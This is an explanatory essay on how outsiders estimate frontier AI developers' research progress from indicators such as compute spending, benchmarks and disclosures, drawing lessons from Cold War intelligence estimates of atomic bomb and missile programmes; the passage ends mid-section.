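# Estimating progress in frontier AI research from external indicators

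## What an outside estimate measures and what evidence it can use

Frontier AI research aims to build AI models more capable than any that exist. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, do most of it, and they publish only part of what they learn. An *outside estimate* is a judgement of how far one of these developers has got, made by someone without full access to its internal data. It is based on *indicators*, which are observable things that depend on how far the research has advanced, such as test scores, power contracts and job advertisements.

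Governments have the clearest need for such estimates. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) argues that American policymakers cannot track the abilities emerging inside private companies or verify the security meant to protect them from theft and sabotage. The months before a model's release could also give defenders time to fix software flaws, if people outside the company know what is coming. Rival developers want to know who is ahead and, lately, who is slowing down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its improvement of model capabilities, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A company inclined to slow down has to judge whether the others are doing the same. Evaluators, the organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, must write tests hard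 enough for models they have not yet seen. The public has money at stake as well as safety. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, so anyone who buys its shares is relying on research they cannot inspect.

Developers have the most reason to hide the evidence that would explain their progress, so the best evidence stays private and outsiders mostly work with what is left. Between August and October 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the results, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder,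 defended the redactions in a statement printed by ETV Bharat, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving other companies a roadmap for going faster.

### How developers build and test a frontier model

A developer trains a model in two stages. In *pretraining*, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of data in a very large body of text, code and other material. Its average prediction error is called its *log-perplexity*, or pretraining loss; lower is better. Pretraining has historically taken most of the *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. In *post-training*, the developer makes the model useful to people by training it on examples of good answers, and by having it attempt problems and reinforcing the attempts that score well. A developer can repeat post-training on the same pretrained model, so a model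 can improve a good deal without a new pretraining run that outsiders might notice.

The developer or its customers may then use the model as an *agent*, inside software that lets it run programs, read the results and continue for many steps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this shift at the company, from chatbots that wrote short snippets for people to paste into an editor to agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. An agent's performance depends partly on the surrounding software and the amount of computing allowed per task, so two honest testers can get different scores from the same model.

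A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the usual cycle, in which models learn to ace a test soon after it appears (*saturation*), somebody writes a harder one, and the new scores can't be compared with the old. One remedy is a *capability index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Another remedy is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR timed human experts on very different tasks to put them on this common scale. The tasks range from software chores of a few seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

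Anyone can run such tests on a released model. The *public frontier* is the best performance among models that outsiders can use or test. The *internal frontier* is the best performance among all the models a developer has, released or not. It is usually higher than the best performance of the developer's released models, because models spend weeks or months inside the company first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, was available internally for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Some of the time before release goes to safety testing. But Delaney and Acharya point to a second motive for delay, which grows as models improve: when a model speeds up research, the company benefits from keeping it from competitors.

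An estimate of progress can depend on whether the frontier includes unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI developing its own successors), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic's public models alone can be read as showing one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks that reading fails once METR's data on unreleased models are added to the same chart.

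### Level, rate, lag and threshold

"How far along are they?" can mean at least four things, and an estimate of one is often a poor guide to another.

The *level* of capability is what a developer's best model can do at a given date. Delaney and Acharya report that, by METR's measurements, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person around two hours. This two-hour time horizon would be shorter at an 80% success rate and might be quite different for other kinds of work.

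The *rate of change* is how fast the level rises. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of METR's 2026 update, put the growth of time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. *Acceleration* is the current rate divided by an earlier rate on the same measure. Because this growth compounds, the rates should be compared using doubling times, not by dividing ten by three, which would give 3.3. Threefold growth a year means a doubling every 7.6 months and tenfold growth means one every 3.6 months, so the acceleration is about 2.1.

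A developer can improve quickly without being in the lead. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the speed-up looks smaller compared with other companies' models than with Anthropic's own past. One explanation METR offers is that Anthropic was catching up.

*Lag* is the time between the leader reaching a given performance and a follower reaching it. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the ECI, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, with an average score gap of 8 points. The lag can shrink even when the score gap stays the same. Eight points in four months is roughly two points a month, so if the leaders doubled their pace and the followers stayed 8 points behind,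 the lag would halve to two months. The lag also varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

Whether a developer has crossed a *stated threshold* is a yes-or-no question, and the answer depends as much on the threshold's wording as on the models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, contains a threshold for automated research. One way to meet it is to make two years' worth of baseline progress in one year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two statements Anthropic made about this threshold in November 2026. On November 9, in the test report for its newly released Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. On November 10, it told investors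 in a filing that the company had met it. The statements can both be true, because the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed, and the filing relied on expectations about future models.

Outsiders with access to the data had already found it hard to tell whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed it, which Anthropic had denied in August. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. Someone who knew Anthropic's rate of progress fairly well could still have misjudged whether its models had crossed the threshold.

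### Five kinds of indicator

Indicators differ in where they come from and in whether they lead the research or trail it.

*Inputs* are the resources research uses: chips, electricity, money and staff. They are leading indicators, since a developer has to pay for a data centre before it can train anything there. Hürriyet Daily News reported that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of sales at its pace in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an early-2025 essay on how to tell fast progress towards artificial general intelligence from slow, lists data-centre spending as an indicator because that spending reflects both the big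 companies' resources and their private confidence.

Spending is still only a rough guide to progress, because developers also use their chips to serve paying customers and can speed up without a matching rise in inputs. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so an analyst who counted only chips would have missed the acceleration.

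*Outputs* are released models, their benchmark scores, and the proofs or programs they produce. Outsiders can check these directly, which makes them the firmest evidence about the public frontier, but they lag behind the research. Zinner points out that a speed-up appears in benchmark scores only after developers have done the work behind it. Delayed releases lengthen the lag. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and, according to The Indian Express, had still not released them in early November. The abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

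*Traces of people and publications* are papers, patents, job advertisements and staff moves. A developer advertises for specialists before the work begins, but its papers come out only after the experiments, and it may delay publication further. It can also be a trace when a group stops publishing on a subject around the time its results become valuable. These traces can show what a developer is working on, but rarely how well the work is going.

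*Developers' disclosures* are the figures and statements that companies release, by choice or because the law requires it. Figures about past work lag behind current progress. Plans and forecasts give earlier signs of it, but outsiders have to take the developer's word for them. Much of the material never reaches the public, and Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that foundation model companies increasingly share information privately.

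A published number may also measure something other than progress. In 2026 Anthropic announced that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. That is evidence about *uplift*, how much more a researcher gets done with AI help than without it, and uplift can be far larger than acceleration. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average around 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reported that over the same period the company's benchmark scores were growing about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The productivity figure comes from interviews and informal polls, so it may well be inflated. Even if it were exact, researchers who code faster still have to wait for experiments to run.

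Even a candid developer does not always recognize an acceleration as it happens. In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. Zinner found that Anthropic amended the text a week later to admit that this had already happened to it.

*Inside access* means that a developer lets outsiders examine unreleased models, internal data or staff. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how its researchers studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Of the five kinds of evidence, this is the closest to the research. It shows progress earlier than any evidence that depends on public release, though readers get the findings weeks late and incomplete. The developer also decides who gets access. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but the companies give it access and free use of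 their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### How much a single sign is worth

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a developer has a large unannounced training project, and notices a burst of hiring for data-centre engineers. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly the hiring supports that hypothesis. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In an invented example, if the hiring burst occurs in 60% of cases where a large project exists and in 20% of cases where none does, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.20 = 3.

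Suppose 10 of 100 developers have such a project, and the hiring burst appears at six of those 10 (60%) and at 18 of the other 90 (20%), which gives a ratio of 3. Of the 24 developers with the burst, six have a project, so seeing the burst raises the chance of a project from 10% to 25%. The odds triple, from 1:9 to 3:9. If the analyst had started from an even chance, the same sign would have raised it to 75%, so the starting point matters as much as the sign. An analyst with several independent signs can multiply their ratios.

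Not seeing the burst is also evidence, but weaker. It happens in 40% of cases with a project and 80% of cases without one, a ratio of one half, which lowers the probability of a project from 10% to about 5%.

If the hiring burst instead occurs in 60% of cases whether or not there is a project, 6 of the 10 developers with a project show it, as do 54 of the 90 without one. Of the 60 developers that show it, 6 have a project, which is 10%, the same as the analyst's starting estimate. The ratio is 1, so the burst provides no evidence about whether there is a project, however often it accompanies real ones. A company's refusal to discuss unreleased models is equally uninformative if the company refuses every such question as a matter of policy.

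Evidence from inside a company can be nearly as weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, which drew on a survey of how staff used its models. METR concluded that the cited results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size and to the granularity and framing of the questions, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. If employees would give much the same answers whether the risk was high or low, the ratio is close to 1, and asking more employees the same questions would do little to change that.

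## How rival atomic bomb programmes were estimated

During and after the Second World War, governments tried to estimate how far their rivals had got in building an atomic bomb. They had much the same kinds of evidence that outsiders now have about AI companies: publications, staff, raw materials, buildings and occasional inside information. Many archives have since opened, so historians can compare the estimates with what the rivals were doing.

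A bomb needs several kilograms of a material whose nuclei split (*fission*) in a fast chain reaction. The two main options are uranium-235 and plutonium. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, which a country can separate out in a very large plant. More than 99% is uranium-238, which cannot sustain such a reaction, but a reactor turns some of it into plutonium, which the country can then extract chemically. Most reactors need a *moderator*, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The United States pursued both methods at once, and used uranium in the Hiroshima bomb and plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb.

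### Flerov and the missing papers

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger. Soviet nuclear research stopped when Germany invaded the following year, and Flerov became an air force lieutenant, but he kept reading physics when he could. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that foreign journals had stopped printing articles on uranium, which had appeared regularly before the war. He concluded that the work had become secret and that other countries were building a bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging that Soviet research resume.

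He gave no dates or quantities and claimed only that a foreign project existed. The silence was good evidence for this claim because physicists had such strong reasons to publish. The historian Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* how hard it was to stop them. Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, asked colleagues to keep their results on chain reactions secret from Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris declined the proposal and published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, enough to make a chain reaction look possible. Physicists in Britain and Germany read the paper and alerted their governments.

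Americans changed their minds about open publication only after the fall of France. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee, which held back the sensitive ones. Scientists who complied gave up priority and reputation, so they were unlikely to do it for a subject of no military interest.

Flerov still had to rule out the possibility that fission papers were missing only because the war had reduced scientific publishing overall. TIME (1942) reported that technical journals were up to 50% thinner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American journals would normally have printed eight fission papers in the period he checked. If the war had halved output on every subject, he should have expected four, and the probability of finding none would have been about 2% (e⁻⁴, if papers appear independently of each other). If physicists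 were withholding their results, that probability might have been 90%, giving a likelihood ratio of about 50 in favour of withholding.

That figure is too generous, because war work could draw researchers out of a whole field at once, so their papers did not disappear independently. The physicist Edward Condon told TIME that the only cyclotrons still running were making radioactive materials for medical research. Elsewhere in the same magazine, TIME reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, which was a better clue.

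The silence was also better evidence of physicists' fears than of a government project. When Breit's committee started work, the official American uranium committee was almost inactive, according to Weart. At its meeting in April 1940, an admiral had suggested that the scientists censor themselves if they thought it necessary. A Soviet reader who inferred a vast American bomb programme from the missing papers would have been wrong in autumn 1940 but right by April 1942, though the journals looked no different. The same caution applies when an AI company stops publishing on a subject.

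Ptak, a bookseller who writes on the history of science, reports as another clue that no American replied in print to the discovery Flerov helped make in 1940. He adds that Stalin's pact with Hitler was reason enough for Americans not to reply.

It is doubtful whether Flerov's letter to Stalin changed anything. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* calls it unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, and The New York Review of Books doubts that it would have been enough by itself. Flerov had inferred that there was a secret, but Soviet intelligence already had better evidence. A spy in London had confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). By October, Soviet intelligence had the text of a report by the British government's uranium committee that analysed the military use of atomic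 energy and recommended how to proceed, according to Dyakov and Gurevich's history of Flerov's institute, *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (2013). In September 1942, the State Committee of Defence's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942) ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume research and report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb was possible.

### The German lead that did not exist

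The physicists who censored themselves were worried about Germany, with good reason. German chemists had discovered fission in December 1938. Germany had some of the best physicists in the world, and by 1940 it also had the materials. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) lists the Czech uranium mines, more than 1,000 tons of uranium concentrate in occupied Belgium, and a heavy-water plant in Norway. In May 1942 James Conant, one of the heads of American wartime research, judged that the Germans might be ahead by as much as a year, but hardly more. He reasoned that they had started in 1939 from the same facts as the British and Americans and still had plenty of competent scientists.

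Conant used inputs and a starting date to estimate how far the German programme had advanced, but he had no measure of how many people Germany had put to work on it. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist whose calculations had helped start the British project, looked for evidence of this in the lists of university lectures that a German journal printed every term. He found most of the physicists he knew still teaching their usual subjects in their usual places. A crash programme would have pulled many of them out of their universities, as the American one did. By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany was not doing large-scale work on a bomb. The Americans were less willing to rely on such signs, because wrongly dismissing a German bomb would be far worse for them than wrongly fearing one.

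General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the American bomb programme), sent a mission called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out how far the German project had progressed. In late 1944, its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, and his team found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading member of the German project, in Strasbourg. The letters and calculations showed that as late as that summer the Germans were still experimenting on a small scale and had no working reactor. The Americans had started their first reactor in December 1942. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in any reasonable time.

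He was right, but the estimate came late. According to Kovalchuk and colleagues, German work stalled in 1942 and effectively ended as a serious effort in 1943. The Americans therefore spent at least a year racing a programme that was no longer a serious competitor.

One reason for the German failure was a mistake that the Allies could not see and had helped to cause. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that it absorbs extremely few, so graphite would work as a moderator. Fermi thought it absurd to keep this secret but did so when a senior colleague asked him to. German scientists made their own measurement and got it wrong. According to Weart, they abandoned carbon for heavy water and never had enough of it. Conant's premise that both sides had started from the same facts therefore stopped being true within about a year, because one side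 no longer shared what it learned.

In *The Nuclear Spies*, Vince Houghton treats the German case as an intelligence success and the later Soviet case as a failure. According to Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton attributes the difference to organisation, because Groves had centralised the work on Germany under his own authority. Centralisation may well have helped, but Groves also had an army that could get him access to the German programme's papers, which was not possible in the Soviet Union.

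### The Soviet bomb and the wrong bottleneck

After the war, the job of predicting the first Soviet bomb fell to the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), the analytical arm of what became the CIA. Other people had their own opinions. Groves expected the Soviet Union to need 20 years, and President Truman thought it would never match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. ORE was far less complacent than either. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, gives its successive estimates, and a British one for comparison:

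| Date of estimate | Made by | First Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | ORE | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | ORE | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| 1 July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 23 July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

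The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these. A CIA memorandum of 20 September, three weeks after the test, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, which was almost four years too late. Even the "earliest possible" date was about ten months too late. Steury remarks that the projections had become "more precise but less accurate" with analysis. The vague first estimate of 1946, which its drafters called educated guesswork at best, was closer than the later ones.

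ORE's nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project's own intelligence section. They had hoped to follow Soviet work through published papers, but Soviet security prevented this. By March 1948 CIA field reports said that no useful scientific information was coming out of the country. The analysts relied instead on industrial capacity, the size of facilities and the supply of raw materials, and based their timetable on the American project.

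In a report of 1 June 1947, the analysts judged that the Soviet Union had at most a very small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had first operated in December 1942. The American project had taken about 31 months to get from that reactor to a test explosion in July 1945. The analysts evidently added the same 31 months to June 1947 to get January 1950, the date they gave as the "absolute lower limit" for a single Soviet bomb. They labelled it the worst case because it assumed that the Soviet Union could match the American pace.

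The Soviet programme did match the American pace. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, and the bomb test followed 32 months later. An analyst who had known the start date and copied the American timetable would have predicted early August 1949 and been about three weeks out. Steury holds that American experience did not offer a valid timeline, since the Soviet Union had spies, captured German scientists and the certainty that a bomb could work. These advantages were real, but poor ore and a ruined economy happened to slow the programme by roughly as much. Most of the error came from the analysts' decision that the Soviet programme must be much slower than the American one.

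Analysts based their estimate of the Soviet programme on its uranium supply. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, with a uranium content of 50% or more, while the Soviet Union had to use ore that often contained 1–2%. An Anglo-American trust had bought up foreign sources, and export controls covered the equipment. Prewar geological surveys seemed to show how much uranium remained within Soviet reach, and the analysts believed it was too little for a large programme. Capping an estimate of an AI developer's progress by the chips it is known to own relies on the same kind of argument, which holds only if there is no other supply and no way to use the known supply more efficiently.

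#### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The analysts received good evidence against the uranium estimate more than two years before the test. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun producing 500 kilograms of distilled metallic calcium a day, or about 15 tons a month. By mid-January the figure was 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Very pure calcium is useful for extracting uranium metal from its compounds.

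In a memoir released by the CIA, Henry Lowenhaupt, a scientist who worked on the case, describes what his team asked its contacts in Europe to find out. Besides the amounts of calcium and its destination, the team wanted to know which ordinary German industries used calcium, and how much. This mattered because they needed to judge how probable so much calcium would be without a uranium programme, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. They learned that there was almost no chance of its being there for any other reason. In mid-1947 a source produced shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where a German team was already known to be making uranium metal. Samples proved pure enough for that use, and wartime aerial photographs of the plant supported the production figures.

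According to Steury, the calcium implied production of up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The June 1947 report acknowledged that this much calcium pointed to two plutonium reactors, but dismissed the idea because the estimated reserves, 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground, could not support them. At 60 tons a month, these reserves would have run out in under four years.

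The two estimates conflicted, and the analysts kept the one based on uranium reserves, which had weaker support. The calcium figures were current and came from a source inside the plant. The reserves figure was inferred from old surveys, though the country was huge and its geologists were searching for uranium. By 1946 the Soviet Union was mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of. In the summer of 1948 the CIA told the president that Soviet reserves were higher than previously supposed, but six months later it reported that the information did not justify changing its estimates.

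Lowenhaupt blamed hubris. Steury suggests that analysts trained as scientists trusted geology more than an informant. He also points out that none of ORE's roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet atomic programme. Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained a month after the test that the estimates had relied entirely on geological reasoning from prewar data.

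#### How much the spies explain

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, gave the Soviet Union key information on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing it. But until at least 1950, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) did not believe that the Soviet Union had gained anything from its spies in the Manhattan Project.

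The National Security Archive estimates that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Kovalchuk and colleagues say about a year, but they write from the institute that grew out of the Soviet bomb laboratory and so may lean towards crediting the scientists. Without espionage, the Soviet bomb would then have come between August 1950 and August 1951 instead of in August 1949. Even the later date is almost two years before the most probable date in the American estimate, so espionage accounts for at most about half of the American error. It could account for all of the British error.

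#### Detecting the test

The Soviet government did not announce its test. The Americans found out because Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had pressed for a system to detect explosions at long range, and it was ready just in time. On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up radioactive dust on a filter paper.

Chemists can also use such dust to date an explosion. Fission produces many radioactive substances in known proportions, and each decays at its own rate. Suppose the amount of one substance halves every four days, while another barely decays. If the ratio of the first to the second has fallen to a quarter of its original value, the explosion was eight days ago. Chemists could check the date with several pairs of substances, and their results pointed to the last days of August.

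Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, the test might have remained secret without the detection system. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* says the Soviet leaders were probably stunned, because they had not known that the Americans had such a system. A few weeks later the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, said he didn't think the agency had been taken by surprise, but its estimates make this hard to believe.

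The dust was nearly conclusive evidence that the Soviet Union had a bomb, but it could appear only after the programme had succeeded. The calcium evidence, which was available two years earlier, left it unclear when the programme would succeed.

#### The next estimate erred the other way

Because the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb much earlier than expected, some Americans now assumed that it was ahead. Advocates of the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, argued that the Soviet Union might well be leading in developing that too. Truman approved the American programme in January 1950, just as Fuchs was confessing to the British. Edward Teller, the physicist who pressed hardest for the weapon, argued that Fuchs might have given the Soviet Union a head start.

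In May 1952 the physicist Hans Bethe objected that Fuchs had known only the early American designs, that these were wrong in every important respect, and that Soviet designers who relied on them would fail as the Americans had. Holloway reports that Russian documents support Bethe. Soviet scientists worked on a version of the early American design until 1954 without success, and the hydrogen bomb they tested in August 1953 was a different design of their own. The United States had exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device nine months earlier. Whether stolen work is correct matters more than what was stolen, and in 1950 the Americans did not yet know whether their own design was correct.

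### China's first bomb

Fifteen years after the Soviet test, American analysts could photograph a rival's nuclear plants from satellites. On 26 August 1964 they issued a Special National Intelligence Estimate on the chances of an imminent Chinese test. New pictures of Lop Nor, in China's western desert, had convinced them that a suspicious facility there was a nuclear test site. It had a 325-foot tower of the kind used to hold a bomb, and could be ready in about two months.

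They did not believe that China would have a bomb to put on the tower. The only Chinese plutonium reactor they had identified seemed to have started too recently to produce enough material. They knew of a plant at Lanzhou for separating uranium-235, but did not think it could have made enough either. They thought a test was possible before the end of the year, but believed that, on balance, it "will not occur until sometime after the end of 1964".

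China exploded a bomb at Lop Nor on 16 October. The analysts had read the test site very well, since two months from the date of their estimate would have been 26 October, but they were wrong about the material. American aircraft collected debris from the explosion, as they had in 1949, and it showed that the bomb had used uranium-235. The Lanzhou plant had been producing weapon-grade uranium since January.

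The Americans expected China to test a plutonium bomb first because all four existing nuclear powers, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, had done so. But four cases are a small sample. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for such situations, gives a probability of 1/(4 + 2), or one in six, that the next case will break a run of four.

A one-in-six chance of a uranium bomb would have been worth including in the rest of the estimate. Suppose that a uranium bomb would mean a test in 1964 and a plutonium bomb would not, so the odds of a test that year are 1:5. Suppose also, using an invented figure, that a nearly finished test site is five times as likely when a bomb is almost ready as when it is a year or more away. The odds then rise to 5:5, an even chance. The photographs could therefore have made a test in 1964 as likely as not without overturning the belief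 about plutonium.

The estimate was hedged, and the government did not stick to it. On 29 September Secretary of State Dean Rusk said publicly that China might soon test a bomb, which made the test less of a shock.

The mistake resembles the one over Soviet uranium, although the materials differed. Both times, analysts had a direct sign of large-scale activity, the calcium in 1947 and the tower in 1964. They discounted it because they believed that a necessary material was missing. They based this belief on a list of known sources, and did not count any source that was absent from the list or marked as not yet working.

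### How often the estimates were wrong, and in which direction

Four famous cases are a poor sample, because historians remember surprises. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount tried to improve on this in *Misestimation: Explaining US Failures to Predict Nuclear Weapons Programs* by comparing American estimates of many countries' programmes with what those countries went on to do. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper with almost the same title, describes the approach as a comparative catalogue of intelligence failures. It finds that the United States overestimated some countries' progress and underestimated that of others.

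Montgomery has put more weight on the overestimates. In *Weapons grade*, Koch's article on Montgomery's research, Montgomery presents the missing Iraqi weapons of 2003 as part of a decades-long pattern of exaggerated nuclear threats, which he considers dangerous because it can lead to rash policy. American fears of a Soviet lead in missiles, the "missile gap", date from the same period as several of these nuclear estimates.

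The Soviet and Chinese bombs surprised analysts, but analysts may still have overestimated rival programmes more often than they underestimated them. Underestimates are easier to notice because a test exposes the error on a specific date, whereas a forecast of a bomb in five years can be renewed every year. A fair count of errors has to include the predicted bombs that never appeared.

The count also depends on what the analyst claimed. The statement "This country could build a bomb by 1970" may be true even if the country never tries. The online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, a statistical study of American assessments, deals with this by scoring only testable statements. It breaks down the share that proved correct by country and examines several explanations for an improvement over time. Because of that improvement, the early Cold War record may understate how accurate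 later analysts could be.

There is less agreement on the causes. Analysts' assumption that a rival would follow their own country's route to the bomb explains much of the Soviet case and some of the Chinese one. A thesis called *Intelligence Study on Failed Prediction of Nuclear Programs* divided American intelligence work on the first Soviet, Chinese and North Korean tests into the five phases of the intelligence cycle, which runs from deciding what to look for to delivering the findings. The failures differed from case to case, which is a reason to distrust any single remedy, including centralisation.

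Estimates of nuclear programmes also can't be corrected by shifting them all towards a more advanced rival, or all towards a less advanced one, because agencies have erred in both directions. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Western agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme, and inspectors were shocked by what they found afterwards. Twelve years later the agencies overestimated it, partly because they remembered having missed so much the first time.

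## How rival missile and biological weapons programmes were estimated

In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies greatly overestimated the number of long-range missiles the Soviet Union would have. In the 1970s and 1980s, they missed most of a Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union tried to hide both, but a missile force needs large launch sites, which a satellite can photograph, while biological weapons research can take place in what looks like an ordinary medical laboratory.

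### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans began to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, and called the difference the "missile gap".

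The government's official forecasts were the National Intelligence Estimates, which the CIA prepared with the intelligence branches of the State Department and the armed services. An agency that disagreed could add a footnote. *The Soviet ICBM Program* (CIA, December 1957) forecast that the Soviet Union would have its first ten missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959. It also forecast that the Soviet Union could probably have 100 about a year after the first ten, and 500 after two or at most three years. The next estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (August 1958, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian), put the first ten missiles in 1959 and the capacity for 500 in 1961 or 1962. The agencies admitted that they had no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs.

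From February 1960, they forecast how many missiles the Soviet Union would actually have on launchers. The table gives the main estimate first, with dissenting or narrower views in brackets.

| Date of estimate | ICBMs on launchers, mid-1961 | ICBMs on launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 (Army and Navy about 140, Air Force 185) | 350–450 (Air Force 640) |
| August 1960 | 150 (Army and Navy 50, Air Force 200) | 400 (Army and Navy 200, Air Force 700) |
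| June 1961 | 50–100 (Army and Navy "a few", Air Force at least 120) | 150–300 (Army and Navy 100–200, Air Force 550) |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (Air Force about 50) | 75–125 (Air Force about 250) |
| Number later found | 4 | 91 |

*Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (Office of the Historian, 1960) gives the February 1960 figures. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (Office of the Historian) and *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (CIA, 1961) give those for August 1960. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961) gives those for September 1961. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a CIA history, gives the June 1961 figures and the numbers later found.

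The CIA's August 1960 forecast for mid-1961, less than a year ahead, was almost 40 times too high. Even the Army and Navy forecasts were off by a factor of more than ten. The forecasts for mid-1963 were proportionally closer because by then the Soviet Union had started to deploy missiles in significant numbers.

#### How capacity became a plan

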